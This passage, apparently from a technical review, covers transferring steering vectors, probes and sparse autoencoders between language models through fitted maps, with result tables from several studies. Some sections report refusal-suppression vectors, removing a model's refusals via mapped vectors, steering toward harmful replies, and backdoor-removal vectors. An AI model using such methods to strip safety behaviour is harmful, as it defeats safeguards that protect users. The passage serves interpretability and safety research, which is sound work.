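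The rotation also needs a reasonable amount of data. With only 1,000 sentences, it did worse than least squares on one of the measures of how well the map preserved each feature's meaning. A ridge map with a well-chosen penalty would have been a fairer comparison, since such a map did about as well as the rotation or slightly better in Murphy and Brostow's tests. Both fits take little compute, so researchers can run both and compare them on held-out concepts.

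## How are steering vectors and probes carried through the map?

Steering vectors and probes are both directions in the source model's space, but they need different maps. To carry a steering vector from model A to model B, we multiply it by W, the matrix that predicts B's states from A's. To carry a probe, we use the matrix from a second regression, which predicts A's states from B's. Using W for a probe can leave it at chance level, and the code will run without an error because both matrices give a vector of the right length.

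### The two rules

Suppose steering changes a source state from h to h + v, where v is a row of d_A numbers. The mapped state then changes by

(h + v)W + b − (hW + b) = vW

The constant b cancels, so the carried steering vector is vW, whatever state we started from.

If a steering vector v is the average state of one group of texts minus that of another, vW is the same difference computed from the mapped states. It equals the target model's own difference whenever the map's average error is the same for both groups. A map can therefore carry a steering vector well even if it predicts individual states badly.

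A probe w is a column of d_A numbers that turns a source state into a score, h_A w. In model B we only have h_B, so we first need an estimate of h_A. A regression in the reverse direction provides one:

h_A ≈ h_B R + c

where R has d_B rows and d_A columns. Multiplying by w gives

h_A w ≈ h_B R w + c w

The carried probe is therefore Rw. The last term adds a constant to every score, so it doesn't change how texts rank, but it matters if the probe has a fixed threshold.

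With centred states and plain least squares, R = Y⁺X, so Rw = Y⁺(Xw). The vector Xw holds the source probe's scores on the n texts, so carrying the probe is the same as regressing those scores on the target model's states. Carrying a single probe therefore doesn't require computing all of R. Both points also hold for ridge regression with a fixed penalty.

For example, suppose model B stores the same two coordinates as model A but multiplies the first by 10. W has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, and R has 0.1 and 1. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), which is the same change in B's units. The probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). The original probe scores the source state (2, 3) as 5. The corresponding target state is (20, 3), and the carried probe also scores it as 0.1 × 20 + 3 = 5. If we had multiplied the probe by W instead, its weights would be (10, 1) and its score would be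 10 × 20 + 3 = 203.

The two rules agree when the map is a rotation, because the reverse map is then Wᵀ.

### What a round trip loses

In this example R is the inverse of W, because each model's state determines the other's exactly. Between real models, least squares shrinks its predictions in both directions, so R is not the inverse of W.

Suppose each model has a single coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. Least squares gives W = 0.8 and R = 0.8, whereas the inverse of W would be 1.25. Sending a state to B and back multiplies it by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

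The inverse of W is also worse than the reverse regression for carrying probes, even when it exists. Suppose each model has two independent coordinates, the first with a correlation of 0.8 between the models and the second with a correlation of 0.2, and the source probe is (1, 1). The reverse regression turns it into (0.8, 0.2), whose scores have a correlation of 0.58 with the original probe's. The inverse turns it into (1.25, 5), which puts most of the weight on the weakly correlated coordinate and lowers the correlation to 0.27.

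W also affects steering vectors, turning (1, 1) into (0.8, 0.2). If the target model's own vector for the concept is (1, 1), the carried vector points 31 degrees away from it, and making the carried vector longer doesn't change that angle.

### A test between three model families

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker compared how well steering vectors and probes transfer when each follows its own rule. They fitted ridge maps between LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on neutral text, and tested the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment.

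They first checked whether one direction could serve as both probe and steering vector. Let Δ be the difference between the average states of the two classes (true and false answers, for instance), C the covariance of the states within each class, and τ the average variance per coordinate in C. They computed directions of the form

(C + kτI)⁻¹Δ

for values of k from 0.001 to 1,000. A large k gives nearly the plain mean difference Δ. A small k puts less weight on directions along which texts of the same class vary a lot.

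The best probes had k between 1 and 3. The mean difference was a much worse probe. It scored a random text with the concept above a random text without it only 60 to 89% of the time. But the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference, with k between 10 and 316. For truthfulness, the direction with k = 1 had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker therefore carried a good probe with R and the mean difference with W.

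For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the shift from eight negative words to eight positive ones. Stronger steering has more effect but also disturbs the model more, so they compared the directions at strengths that changed next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount.

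The table shows each carried direction's performance as a percentage of the performance of the target model's own direction. For probes, the percentage is based only on performance above chance.

| Concept | Source → target | Probe, correct rule | Probe, steering rule | Steering, correct rule | Steering, probe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA → Qwen | 81 | 62 | 64 | 61 |
| | LLaMA → Gemma | 89 | 10 | 44 | 30 |
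| | Qwen → LLaMA | 83 | 74 | 54 | 39 |
| | Qwen → Gemma | 88 | 10 | 53 | 21 |
| | Gemma → LLaMA | 91 | 83 | 62 | −13 |
| | Gemma → Qwen | 89 | 87 | 69 | −3 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA → Qwen | 89 | 84 | 93 | 85 |
| | LLaMA → Gemma | 86 | −10 | 72 | 32 |
| | Qwen → LLaMA | 91 | 86 | 65 | 45 |
| | Qwen → Gemma | 91 | 17 | 70 | 28 |
| | Gemma → LLaMA | 91 | 86 | 70 | 5 |
| | Gemma → Qwen | 91 | 85 | 81 | 7 |

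Probes kept 81 to 91% of their performance, and steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of their effect. The steering vector kept less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases.

This comparison overstates how well the probes carry over, because their performance measure saturates near 100%. If a probe ranks 97% of text pairs correctly and the gap between the two classes' scores then shrinks by a third relative to their spread, it still ranks 89.5% of pairs correctly, keeping 84% of its performance above chance. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison using this relative gap, assuming normally distributed scores. Carried probes kept 65 to 79% of the gap and still beat the steering vectors in nine cases, including all six for truthfulness.

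### What happens under the wrong rule

Mapping a probe with the steering rule made it moderately worse between LLaMA and Qwen and nearly useless in Gemma. The stretched coordinate in the earlier example suggests that this happens because Gemma's states vary enormously along some directions that have little to do with either concept. Multiplying a probe by W probably adds large components along those directions, which then dominate the score. Gemma's own mean difference has the same weakness when used as a probe. It ranked only 60% of pairs correctly for truthfulness and 63% for sentiment, although steering with it worked.

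Steering vectors worked better when carried by the steering rule than by the probe rule in all 12 cases. Under the probe rule, Gemma's mean differences had almost no effect in the other models. The two rules are the same for an orthogonal Procrustes map, which carried probes about as well as the reverse regression in 10 cases.

### Why steering vectors might lose more

Some of the steering loss may come from the maps rather than real differences between the models. Sadeghi and Becker point out that the maps were much less accurate on texts about the concepts than on neutral text. R² was higher for sentiment than for truthfulness, and the sentiment steering vectors also transferred better. But R² poorly predicts how well steering vectors transfer between individual pairs of models. For truthfulness, the maps into Gemma had the highest R² on the concept texts, yet steering vectors mapped into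 Gemma kept the least of their effect.

A poor map may do less harm to a probe than to a steering vector. A carried probe works as long as the target's state predicts one number, the source probe's score, even if R is wrong about everything else. A carried steering vector adds all its components to the target's state, and any that don't belong to the concept disturb the model's other predictions. The vector therefore reaches the limit on side effects at a weaker push towards the concept.

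A carried vector can work even when its cosine with the target's own mean-difference vector is low. In 10 of the 12 cases, the carried vector was closer to the target's own than vectors computed from shuffled labels were, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.81. For sentiment in Gemma, the cosines were −0.17 and −0.02, but the carried vectors still had 72% and 70% of the effect of Gemma's own. Most of the length of Gemma's own vector lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, so a carried vector can point away from those and still shift sentiment as intended.

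The steering effect also depends on which direction we take from the source. Sadeghi and Becker applied the steering rule to the direction with k = 1, which was close to the best probe. It had only 15 to 56% of the effect of the target's mean difference for truthfulness, and 60 to 95% for sentiment. With k = 10, it had 41 to 74% for truthfulness and 79 to 120% for sentiment.

The same pattern held for a third concept, whether a model could answer a question, with directions computed from 4,000 factual questions. Carried probes kept 89 to 96% of their above-chance performance. Steering towards "unknown" with the target's own vector made the target model decline to answer 18 to 44% more of the questions on which it had given unstable wrong answers. Carried vectors achieved 30 to 79% of that increase. The target probes were further below the maximum score than for the other concepts, and the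 probes' advantage over the vectors held in all six pairs on both scales.

Sadeghi and Becker call the difference between probes and steering vectors a tendency, which seems right. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by criteria they had fixed in advance, mostly because the steering vectors kept between 50 and 80% of their effect. The cases also overlap, since they all come from three models and an oddity in Gemma affects eight of them. The percentages for probes measure how well they rank texts, while those for steering vectors measure a change in log-probabilities, so we can compare them only roughly. A change in log-probabilities also may not change the model's answer. All the transfers used one layer per model, and the texts for the probes differed from the steering prompts.

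### Probes without a fitted map

There is also a way to carry a probe without any regression. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, run a shared set of 300 to 600 anchor texts through both models. They describe each state by its angles to the anchors' states:

arccos(h·a_i / (‖h‖ ‖a_i‖))

where a_i is the state for anchor i. Every model then has one coordinate per anchor, whatever its width, and a probe trained on one model's angles applies directly to another's. They join the states from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, which avoids having to match layers.

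On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance performance, about the same as the probes Sadeghi and Becker carried by ridge regression. The tasks differ, so we can't tell from these results which method is better. Results varied a lot between tasks. When probes had to predict the correct option in two-choice questions, performance barely fell on two science and general-knowledge datasets, but it fell from 89% to 73% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where 50% is chance. The method relies on the models already having similar angles between states. Rotating or rescaling a model's states leaves these angles unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes them.

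### Moving a whole sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder needs both rules at once. It describes a hidden state h using thousands of features, most of which are zero for any given token:

f = σ(hE + e)

and then rebuilds the state from them:

h ≈ fD + d

The function σ sets weak features to zero. Each column of the matrix E is a probe that detects one feature. Each row of D is a kind of steering vector, the direction that one feature adds back to the state.

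To apply model A's autoencoder to model B, Chen and colleagues convert B's state into A's space with R and c, run the autoencoder, and convert the result back with W and b. All the conversions are affine, so they can be absorbed into the autoencoder's own parameters:

E′ = RE, e′ = cE + e

D′ = DW, d′ = dW + b

The detecting directions follow the probe rule and the rebuilding directions the steering rule.

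Even a perfect autoencoder would now return B's state after a round trip through A. Two separate regressions would shrink every component of that state by its squared correlation. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the two maps together, and added a penalty for round trips that don't return to their starting point. The loss for each token is the sum of four squared errors:

- from A's state to B's
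- from B's state to A's
- α times the error of the round trip from A to B and back
- α times the error of the round trip from B to A and back

They tried several values of α and chose 1. The penalty involves the products WR and RW, so the pseudo-inverse can't solve this problem, and they used gradient descent instead.

For a single standardised coordinate with a correlation of 0.8, the penalty raises the best values of W and R from 0.8 to about 0.96. A round trip then keeps 92% of the coordinate instead of 64%, while the prediction error rises only from 0.36 to 0.385. With a correlation of 0.2, the penalty raises W and R from 0.2 to 0.79 and the prediction error from 0.96 to 1.31, which is worse than always predicting the mean. So the penalty makes the map preserve coordinates that the models hardly share, much as a rotation does.

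### How well the joined models predict text

Chen and colleagues also tested the maps by stitching the models together at a middle or later layer. The table gives the next-token loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Path | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
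| Larger model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Smaller to larger | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Larger to smaller | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Smaller to larger and back | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Larger to smaller and back | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

They conclude that a hybrid's next-token predictions stay close to those of the original models, and that the smaller model limits the hybrid's performance. This fairly describes the GPT-2 results. But the Gemma hybrid that starts in the smaller model does worse than either model alone, and typically gives the correct token about 40% of the probability that the larger model does.

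The round trips are much better, and the one from the smaller model through the larger and back loses almost nothing. This is only limited evidence that the models are similar, because the larger model's space is wide enough for W to fit the smaller model's whole state into it, and W and R were trained to recover that state. The one-way results are better evidence of whether the larger model can use what it receives.

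### How much training the transfer saves

The carried autoencoders were poor replacements for ones trained on the larger model. The original autoencoder missed 11% of the variance of the hidden states in GPT-2 small, while the carried one missed 39% in GPT-2 medium. The share rose from 17% to 52% for the Pythia pair and from 21% to 42% for Gemma. This is partly because a carried autoencoder can detect and rebuild features only in a subspace with as many dimensions as the smaller model's hidden states.

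The transferred autoencoders worked better as a starting point for further training, which gave the 30 to 50% saving mentioned earlier for Pythia 160M at about 90% explained variance. Fitting the maps took about 1% of the compute needed to fully train the larger model's autoencoder. For the smallest autoencoders, though, fitting the map took more compute than it saved.

These figures assume that the smaller model's autoencoder already exists. Chen and colleagues estimate that a full autoencoder training run takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for the smaller Pythia model and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the larger. Halving the larger run saves 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, so training an autoencoder on the smaller model just to get the head start would take more computation than it saves. The advantage may also shrink with longer training, because in their approximate fits the error falls faster with added computation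 from a random start than from a carried autoencoder.

Another option is to train one autoencoder for several models from the beginning. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, did this for four models of about 1 billion parameters from different families. Each model has its own E and D, but training pushes each numbered feature to mean the same thing in all four. The shared version kept 96.6% of the variance explained by separate autoencoders. In all 12 ordered pairs of models, features computed from one model rebuilt the other's states more accurately than the best affine map between the states. This takes more training than a single regression, but a new model can be added later without changing the existing features or their descriptions.

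Chen and colleagues found that structural features transferred fairly consistently between the GPT-2 models, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. To distinguish the two kinds, they had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, such as a list of pets in place of a list of fruit. They counted features active in every version as structural and the rest as semantic.

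Their probe results were similarly uneven. They trained probes on small sets of autoencoder features in Pythia 70M, then applied them to Pythia 160M using the autoencoder carried through the map. Averaged over eight datasets, these probes did better than probes on random features, but they did poorly on the datasets about programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probes on the same features in the larger model fixed this, so the features still contained the information even where the original probe weights no longer worked. Ordinary probes on the full hidden state transferred with little loss on average.

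### Steering into another language

To test steering, Chen and colleagues used vectors that switch a model's replies from English to one of 20 other languages. They carried the vectors in both directions between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and counted how many of 163 replies were in the intended language. None of the prompts asked for that language. The table shows the percentages for eight of the languages.

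| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over all 20 languages, vectors from the 9B model worked 29% of the time in the 2B model, compared with 54% for the 2B model's own vectors. Vectors from the 2B model worked 22% of the time in the 9B model, compared with 32% for the 9B model's own. The carried vectors usually worked for German and Spanish but almost never for Czech or Latvian, so the averages obscure large differences between languages.

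Chen and colleagues found that languages more common in web text transferred better. They fitted the maps on mostly English web text, which probably contained very little Latvian. The regression would then have had few states from which to learn where to map the Latvian direction, even though both models may represent the language well. Adding text in the rarer languages to the fitting data would test this explanation, but they did not try it.

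The 9B model's own vectors are a doubtful baseline. They worked for at most 17% of replies in ten languages, including French, Italian and Dutch, and vectors from the smaller model did far better in several of these. The ten languages are consecutive in order of their two-letter codes, from Finnish (fi) to Romanian (ro). A fault in the experiment would explain that better than a property of the model. If there was a fault, 32% understates how well the 9B model's own vectors work, and the carried vectors are further behind than the averages suggest.

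The transfer also needed some data from the receiving model. Their method sets a state's component along the steering vector to its usual value in the intended language, and they measured that value again in the receiving model by running it on text in that language. With some English text as well, they could have computed the receiving model's own steering vector. So the experiment is more useful as a test of whether the two models share these directions than as a way to save work.

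Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well between the chat versions of the two models. They matched the receiving model's own vectors for some instructions but never beat them. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. The web text used to fit the maps contained none of these tokens, but the vectors came from the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the state probably depends heavily on them. The test set was also small, with about ten examples for some instructions, so the vectors may have been noisy before the transfer.

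## How well do steering vectors work after transfer?

Mapped steering vectors usually push the target model's behaviour in the intended direction. In the best-controlled study so far, a refusal vector kept about half of its effect when the map was fitted on ordinary questions, and all of its effect when the fitting data also included 32 prompts of the kinds the vector distinguishes. Several earlier studies report results that look as good or better, but some fitted the map on the same texts that define the vector, which almost guarantees success.

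### Vectors carried by maps from ordinary text

Dong and colleagues tested CONTRANS on two concepts, honesty and toxicity. For honesty, they asked instruction-tuned 7B models the same questions twice, once telling them to pretend to be honest and once to pretend to be dishonest, and used the average difference between the hidden states as the steering vector. They mapped this vector into larger base models and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA. For toxicity, they computed a vector from prompts labelled toxic or harmless and counted toxic replies. The table also shows results for vectors taken from an instruction-tuned model of the same size as the target, which need no map.

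| Target base model | Accuracy, unsteered | 7B vector | Same-size vector | Toxic replies, unsteered | 7B vector | Same-size vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 18% | 37% | 36% | 92% | 34% | 23% |
| Code LLaMA 13B | 17% | 33% | 33% | 79% | 45% | 25% |
| LLaMA 13B | 19% | 31% | 23% | 89% | 45% | 16% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 22% | 34% | 28% | 91% | 40% | 33% |
| Code LLaMA 70B | 20% | 33% | 26% | 89% | 52% | 91% |
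| LLaMA 65B | 17% | 32% | – | 89% | 54% | – |

Accuracy rose by an average of 15.3 points in the 13B models and 13.3 points in the larger ones. The mapped honesty vectors roughly matched or outperformed the same-size vectors, but the mapped toxicity vectors did worse in four of five models. The toxicity vectors had little effect on ordinary text prediction, raising perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by at most 8%.

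The main results include no random direction as a control. Guessing on TruthfulQA gives a little over 20%, and the base models score around that level or below it because the questions are designed to mislead. A vector that only made the answers arbitrary could therefore add a few points. Most of the gains are too large for this to explain, but it could explain the gains from vectors transferred from other model families. LLaMA-7B scored 17.6% unsteered, 21.4% with a vector from Mistral and 23.4% with one from Gemma, compared with 25 to 30% with vectors from three models based on LLaMA 2. Dong and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to differences in architecture and in the amount of training data.

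They also moved emotion vectors between five Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Transfer failed whenever the source or target was one of the two smallest models, which have 14 million and 70 million parameters. In those models, the hidden states for different emotions did not form separate groups, so there was probably no usable direction to move.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* uses an affine map, trained on ten million tokens of general text, to transfer steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. For the chat versions, a third of the fitting data was chat. A mapped vector that suppresses refusal had about the same effect as the 9B model's own vector over a range of strengths. But each plotted point averages only 15 samples. At a rate near 50%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss of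 effect.

The paper also compares mapped and native vectors on multiple-choice tasks, and reports a high correlation between the 9B model's scores with each. This is weak evidence because the same model answers the same questions both times, so the correlation would be exactly 1 even with a steering strength of zero. The paper's formula also adds the constant b to the mapped vector, although b should cancel. Adding it would push every concept's vector in the same direction.

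### Maps fitted on the concept's own texts

Huang and colleagues steered three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) with vectors for 11 concepts, including harmfulness, happiness and sycophancy. They fitted each map by ordinary least squares on the contrasting texts that define the vector. For seven of the concepts, they measured the probability of the answer that shows the concept. The probability with the mapped vector was within about 2 points of the probability with the target model's own vector in all 42 comparisons.

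This match was nearly guaranteed, because the texts gave fewer states than the source models have dimensions. The largest set has 1,000 examples with two texts each, so it gives at most 2,000 states, while the source models have at least 3,584 dimensions. The small discrepancies could come from rounding.

Their second experiment is more informative because it used a map fitted on a different concept's texts. With maps fitted on the harmfulness texts, 88 to 98% of replies were harmful. With maps fitted on another concept's texts, 32 to 64% were harmful in five of the six model pairs and 94% in the sixth. At most 4% of the unsteered models' replies were harmful, so the maps carried some information about harmfulness even when they were fitted on another concept.

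Huang and colleagues report that steering failed to beat the unsteered model in 4 of 216 cases with same-concept maps and 17 of 216 with maps from another concept. But their two results tables list only 108 transfers each, and steering scored worse than the unsteered model in 10 transfers with same-concept maps and 22 with maps from another concept. In all ten same-concept cases, the target model's own vector also failed, as we would expect if it were nearly identical to the transferred vector.

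They also tried a random matrix in place of the fitted map. Their reported matrix norms imply that its entries had a variance of about 1, so it would have lengthened each vector about 60-fold. A vector that long overwhelms the hidden state, and the probabilities ended up near 50%. On questions about cooperating with other AI systems, Qwen2 gave the concept's answer a probability of 9% unsteered, 11% with its own vector and around 50% with the random matrix. The random matrix scored best by this measure, which shows why a control vector needs to be the same length as the vector it is compared with.

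In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors for refusing harmful prompts and for removing backdoors, which are planted triggers that make a model misbehave. In an earlier LessWrong post, Oozeer and colleagues reported a 96% transfer rate between models from one family that they had fine-tuned on identical backdoor data. The shared data probably made these models more alike than two independently trained models would be.

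Oozeer and colleagues mostly used a non-linear autoencoder, which they trained on the same data that defined the steering vectors. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* describes their affine-map results as mixed or negative. A non-linear map f has a disadvantage for steering, because the change f(h + v) − f(h) depends on the state h, so there is no single mapped vector to add. Non-linearity may also be unnecessary, since in the study described next, a non-linear kernel regression fitted on ordinary questions kept 54% of a refusal vector's effect, the same share as a linear map.

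### How much depends on the fitting text

In November 2026, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, compared maps fitted on different texts. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted ridge maps for all 110 ordered pairs. The refusal vector was the difference between the average states for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding it should make a model refuse harmless requests. They measured recovery as

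R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

where E is the refusal rate on harmless prompts with the mapped vector or the target's own, and E₀ is the rate without steering. All vectors had the same length. The strength was the lowest tested value at which the target's own vector caused refusal of at least half the harmless prompts, so nobody tuned it for the mapped vector. The table shows averages over 100 pairs, since one model refused too rarely to serve as a target.

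| Map fitted on | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 600 school maths problems | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% |
| The 5,400 questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 102% |
| The 5,400 questions plus 256 of each | 102% |
| The 5,400 questions plus 256 of each from other datasets | 88% |
| 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts only | 101% |

None of these prompts was also used to define or test the vector, so the algebra does not guarantee success. Random directions in the target recovered 1%, and random source directions sent through the map recovered 0%. The 54% has a wide 95% interval of 37 to 70%, and average recovery varies widely by target, from 12% for Qwen2.5 7B to 81% for Gemma 2 2B.

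Increasing the steering strength would not close the gap for the map fitted on ordinary questions. As strength increased, average refusal peaked at 62% with this map, compared with 80% with the map fitted with the added prompts and 88% with the target's own vector.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern by coverage, the share of the source vector that survives ridge shrinkage:

c² = Σ a_i² [σ_i² / (σ_i² + λ)]² / ‖v‖²

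where a_i is the component of the steering vector v along the i-th singular direction of the fitting data. They prove that if the two models are linearly related on both the fitting texts and the vector's own texts, the expected mapped vector differs from the target's own only because of the uncovered part. Average coverage for refusal was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the added prompts. Across all the maps, runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

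They conclude that the refusal mechanism corresponds across models. The 54% result supports some correspondence, but the 102% result adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose the source's hidden state were a single number, 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. Least squares with a constant term, fitted on harmful and harmless prompts, would give a W equal to the target's average hidden state for harmful prompts minus its average for harmless ones. This difference is the target's own refusal vector, so transfer would be perfect even though the source has no refusal mechanism.

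Any source whose states separate the two classes of prompt could produce much of the same result. Random directions can't rule this out, because they don't separate the classes. A better control would fit the map after shuffling the pairs within each class, for example pairing one harmful prompt's source state with a different harmful prompt's target state. If recovery stayed near 100%, the map would need only the class difference.

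Removing refusal from the target was harder than adding it. Projecting the mapped vector out of every layer recovered 71% of the effect with the map fitted on ordinary questions and 82% with the added prompts. Fitting a map at every layer and removing a separate vector from each raised recovery to 101%. A mapped vector can therefore remove a model's refusals about as well as the model's own vector can, although anyone with access to the hidden states could compute that vector directly.

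Armstrong and colleagues also mapped two directions used as probes. With task text added, recovery rose from 16% to 88% for picking correct answers on a science test, and from 77% to 98% on TruthfulQA. Accuracy on film-review sentiment rose from 82% to about 90%, matching the target's own probe. They mapped these probes with W, which is the rule for steering vectors, not the rule for probes. This worked because each probe was a difference of averages. W maps that difference to roughly the target's own difference, which was itself a good probe in most of their models.

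### Controls and steering strength

The studies differ in what they compared the mapped vector with and how they chose its strength:

| Study | Random control for steering | Target's own vector | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | None in the main results | No, but a vector from an instruction-tuned model of the same size | For toxicity, best of a range on validation data |
| Huang and colleagues | Random matrix, much too large | Yes | Fixed for seven concepts, tuned by hand for four |
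| *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* | None | Yes | Shown over a range |
| Vitenko | Random source direction through the same map | Yes, in two of three targets | Tuned on each target |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Three kinds, matched in length | Yes | Set by the target's own vector |

None of them steered with a map fitted on shuffled pairs, a control that Murphy and Brostow used for rotations.

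Sending a random source direction through the map is a useful control because a map can send many vectors towards the same few strong target directions. If one of those directions affects the behaviour, almost any mapped vector will seem to work. This may have happened in a 2026 study by Syed. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Syed mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families and found that random directions changed the behaviour about as much.

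A comparison with the target's own vector is informative only if that vector has a clear effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) reports a study by Agarwal of 20 ordered pairs of five models. Mapped vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the targets' own vectors, 67.3% for a universal vector and 65.7% for the baseline. The 3-point difference between mapped and own vectors is not significant (p = 0.14). More importantly, the targets' own vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, so there was hardly any steering effect to preserve. Agarwal also used the best strength for each pair, which lets chance variation raise the steered scores.

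It is hard to avoid choosing a steering strength for the target model. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tests 150 concepts in three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. As strength increases, success rises and then falls because the steering becomes excessive, and the useful range varies a lot between models and concepts. We can therefore infer little about the right strength for the target from one that works in the source model.

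Results at a single strength can also mislead. Pinto divided a vector's effect on a model acting as an agent by its effect in ordinary chat. For Llama 3.1 8B, this ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the strength. The same problem can arise when comparing a mapped vector with the target's own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also compared the whole curves of effect against strength. By this measure, recovery was 67% for the map fitted on ordinary questions and 95% with the added prompts.

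### A faithful map or a push in roughly the right direction

A mapped steering vector can work even if it points well away from the target model's own vector. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Doubling the mapped vector's length makes its component along the target's vector equal to that vector, but leaves an unwanted perpendicular component about 1.7 times as long. If the unwanted component does little harm, the behaviour changes as intended and the test counts as a success.

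A random vector would rarely steer this well by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with the right direction is typically about 0.016, so it would need to be about 64 times as long to give the same push. If a transferred vector steers well and a matched random vector doesn't, the map therefore carries information about the concept. It may still convert other vectors poorly. When Chen and colleagues transferred language vectors, the same map worked well for German but almost never for Bulgarian.

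Sadeghi and Becker's comparison at equal side effects is stricter because it penalises the unwanted component. Their range of 44 to 93% for maps fitted on neutral text includes the 54% that Armstrong and colleagues found for refusal. Together, the two studies suggest that a vector transferred through such a map usually keeps at least about half of its effect. However, they cover only a few concepts, and vectors for rarer concepts may do much worse.

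### Can weak models guide strong ones?

Dong and colleagues present CONTRANS as a way to align a strong model using a weaker one, and Huang and colleagues also claim weak-to-strong transfer. The size gap alone does not seem to be a serious obstacle. Armstrong and colleagues found no relation between the size gap and the recovery of refusal once the fitting data included harmful and harmless prompts. In their tests, steering Llama 3.1 70B with vectors from Llama 3.2 1B gave a recovery of 101%. Recovery in their two smallest targets was 97% and 102%, whereas Agarwal had found that transfer degrades in models below about 1.7 billion parameters.

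Some of the most striking results, however, depend little on the weak model. Huang and colleagues got harmful replies from Qwen2 0.5B at most 54% of the time using its own vector, but after mapping, the same vector raised the rate in Qwen2 7B to between 86 and 88%. They fitted the map on the 128 harmfulness examples, which supply at most 256 states, fewer than the small model's 896 dimensions. The mapped vector was therefore a weighted sum of the 7B model's own states, and the small model determined only the coefficients in that sum.

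The honesty vectors are better evidence that the source model matters. Vectors from the 7B base models raised the 13B models to only 25 to 27% on TruthfulQA, compared with 31 to 37% for vectors from the instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning had apparently given the small models a more effective honesty direction, and the map preserved some of that advantage. Dong and colleagues' main results don't include a vector computed in the large base model itself, so we can't tell how much better the mapped vector was than the target's own.

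Vitenko's transferred vectors also shortened outputs more than the larger models' own vectors did. A direction from a 1.7B Qwen model shortened the output of the 8B, 30B and 235B models by 32%, 30% and 35%. Vectors computed in the 8B and 30B models as a difference of averages shortened it by 27% and 26%. Random directions sent through the maps made outputs longer. But Vitenko found the small model's direction with a different method, which edits a written description of the hidden state. When Vitenko instead mapped the small model's difference of averages, it shortened output by 22% in the 8B model, less than that model's own vector, and by 31% in the 30B model, more than that model's own vector. The advantage may therefore come mostly from the method used to find the direction.

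In most of these experiments, the vector triggers something the strong model can already do. Armstrong and colleagues included a model as a refusal target only if it already refused at least half of harmful prompts and its own vector worked. Dong and colleagues suspect that their method only shifts the target along a concept direction it already has, and doubt it could improve abilities such as coding or reasoning.

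Someone also has to judge the strong model's output to set the steering strength. Dong and colleagues could eliminate toxic replies with a large strength, but the replies often became incoherent, so they chose the strength on validation examples. This is easy for toxicity but would be much harder for a behaviour that people can't evaluate in the strong model, which is where guidance from a weaker model would be most valuable.

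Mapping rarely saves much work for vectors defined by labelled texts, because we can run the same texts through the target model and compute its own vector. In Armstrong and colleagues' tests, a vector computed this way from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts recovered 97% of the refusal effect. Mapping is more useful when the direction comes from a tool that exists only for the small model, such as Vitenko's description tool or a sparse autoencoder, or when the labelled texts are no longer available.

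## How can one tell whether a fitted map is reliable?

Low error on the fitting data is the weakest evidence that a fitted map is reliable, because with too few pairs the map can fit even shuffled pairs perfectly. A high R² on new text is stronger evidence, and a high R² on the kind of text where the map will be used is stronger still. The most demanding test is whether the target model behaves as intended when it receives the mapped vectors.

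### What R² can hide

R² compares the map's squared errors with those from always predicting the mean target state ȳ:

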